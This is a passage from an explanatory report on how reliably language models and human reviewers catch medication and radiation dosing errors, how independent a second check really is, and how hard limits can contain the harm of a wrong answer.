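| Qwen3-14B with package inserts | Prescriptions | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | NHS patient records | 0% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Calculations, result only | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Calculations, result only | 3% | 0% |

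The rows are not a ranking, because the errors differ in kind and size. Most of the planted calculation errors were large, and all the inputs were correct. Errors were also far more common in these tests than in most real work. Nusrat estimates that if only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from the seven weaker models would point to real errors.

The NHS row comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, which also shows that an LLM can correctly flag a patient but misidentify the problem. The system flagged all 206 patients whose medicines needed attention, but it identified exactly the right problems in only 121 of them and proposed fully appropriate action for 71 of those. It also rightly left 59 patients alone, so it was completely correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 47%. In three reviews, it misidentified the same heart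 medicine in three different ways, once as an opioid. A lookup in a drug database would prevent that kind of mistake.

A checking model can do more harm by correcting a value than by flagging it. Nusrat looked at the 71 false alarms that three of the weaker models raised when they saw only the result. Every one came with a wrong "corrected" value, so software that applied the corrections automatically would have replaced 71 right numbers with wrong ones.

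Finding an error is also harder than recognizing it in a list. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, compared 18 models with 27 pharmacists on RxBench, a test of prescription review. On questions with five options and one right answer, the pharmacists averaged 83% to 90%, depending on seniority, and the best model scored 94%. On questions that required finding the problem and proposing a solution, the best model scored 0.43 out of 1, and the most senior pharmacists 0.32. These scores combine misses, false alarms and the quality of the proposed solution, so they don't give a miss rate. The exam was also closed-book, which disadvantaged the pharmacists, who can look up a dose at work.

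### Review by people

None of these studies measured how often people notice a single wrong digit planted in fluent text. The closest figures suggest that people miss a lot. In the Chinese study, two junior pharmacists working without AI missed 28 of the 62 faulty prescriptions (45%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 151 correct ones (6%). However, only 11 of the faulty prescriptions had a dosing problem, and most involved a drug that didn't fit the diagnosis.

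The doctors in Ben Abacha and colleagues' test missed about one in five wrong drug treatments, even though they knew they were looking for errors. Doctors checking a scribe's draft may read less closely, and in the Davis pilot 15% of notes went into the record unedited. Nusrat cites incident data from one institution where physicists' review of radiation plans missed most of the errors it could have caught.

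AI help can improve these results considerably. When the pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' study saw the model's alerts and the supporting text from the package inserts, they missed only one of 62 faulty prescriptions and wrongly flagged five correct ones. The model had flagged all 62, so a pharmacist apparently dismissed one correct alert. The pharmacists mainly helped by removing false alarms, dismissing at least 10 of the model's 15.

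The average review time fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. The shorter review could become dangerous if the model misses something, because a pharmacist who has learned to rely on the alerts may spend little time looking for other problems. The study could not test this, because the model missed nothing.

In an earlier study in Singapore, the AI was less reliable. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six pharmacists 40 complex invented cases containing 91 errors. With help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pharmacists' accuracy rose from 46% to 61%, a difference that could be due to chance, but their accuracy on dosing errors fell from 52% to 43%. The model had no dosing guide, and Ong and colleagues compare the result with a finding that wrong AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. The dosing figures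 may be noisy, but they are a reason to test AI help on dosing errors separately.

A check can also fail by raising too many alarms. Ong and colleagues report that doctors override as many as 95% of the safety alerts from conventional rule-based systems, and that many of these alerts are irrelevant to the patient. A correct alert about a tenfold overdose may do little good if it looks like the 19 before it that the doctor had good reason to ignore.

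Reviewers can also be swayed by an answer they have already seen. In the NHS study, the clinician read the system's output before judging each patient and agreed with it 95.7% of the time about whether there was a problem. The system often gave different verdicts when the researchers reran it, and they estimated that these new verdicts would have matched the clinician's only about 88% of the time. If the clinician had judged each patient independently, the old and new verdicts should have matched the clinician's about equally well. The gap of about 8 percentage points suggests that the clinician sometimes went along with the output. Reviewers could avoid some of this influence by writing down their own dose before they see the model's.

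### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first check misses 100, and the number left after the second depends on how many of those 100 it also misses:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Errors left | Combined miss rate |
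|---|---|---|
| 10% (the checks are independent) | 10 | 1% |
| 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 100% (the checks miss the same errors) | 100 | 10% |

A 1% miss rate therefore depends on assuming that the two checks fail independently. Researchers can't confirm that from the separate miss rates. They have to run both checks on the same errors and count how many get past both. Ghafouri's results allow such a count for tenfold overdoses. MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine and the other judges missed none, so pairing it with any of them would have caught all nine.

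But two language models can also miss the same errors. Nusrat ran 20 tests of one error, the omission of a correction for distance from the radiation source, which makes the dose 3% to 6.5% too high. This is a missing step rather than a wrong token, but it shows how checks can share a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When it acted as a checker and saw only the result, it accepted all 20 wrong results and flagged 19 of the 20 correct ones, so it would not have caught the error in its own calculations.

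Using the right method in its own calculations didn't guarantee that a model would catch the error either. Claude Opus 5.5 included the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 20. Checking with a model from another company may therefore help, but a developer would need to test the particular pair. Guidelines for radiation treatment recommend a second calculation with a separate method and separate data, which also protects against wrong inputs.

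Adding checks usually means more false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 5% of correct answers, and either can stop an answer, they stop 9.75% of correct answers. Requiring both to agree reduces that to 0.25%, but then an error gets through if either check misses it. If each check misses 10% of errors, together they miss 19%.

The arithmetic also assumes that one check doesn't affect the other. The Singapore pharmacists did worse on dosing errors when they had AI help, so adding a check can weaken the one already in place.

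### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

When no check is reliable enough, developers can limit the damage an error causes. A software agent with permission to erase only disk 2 can't wipe disk 3, whatever it writes. A pharmacy can set a maximum amount per order, and a lending service can pause trading after a sudden price change. These limits work even if the model is confidently wrong and every reviewer misses the error, as long as the software enforcing them is separate from the model.

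The same approach could limit the harm from AI prescribing. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical ones. No wrong token can then turn a prescription into a morphine overdose. The system could still choose the wrong treatment from the list, such as a cream the patient is allergic to.

The clinic could also loosen human review in stages. Suppose a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. Even if the physician misses nothing and finds no errors in the first 500 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for morphine.
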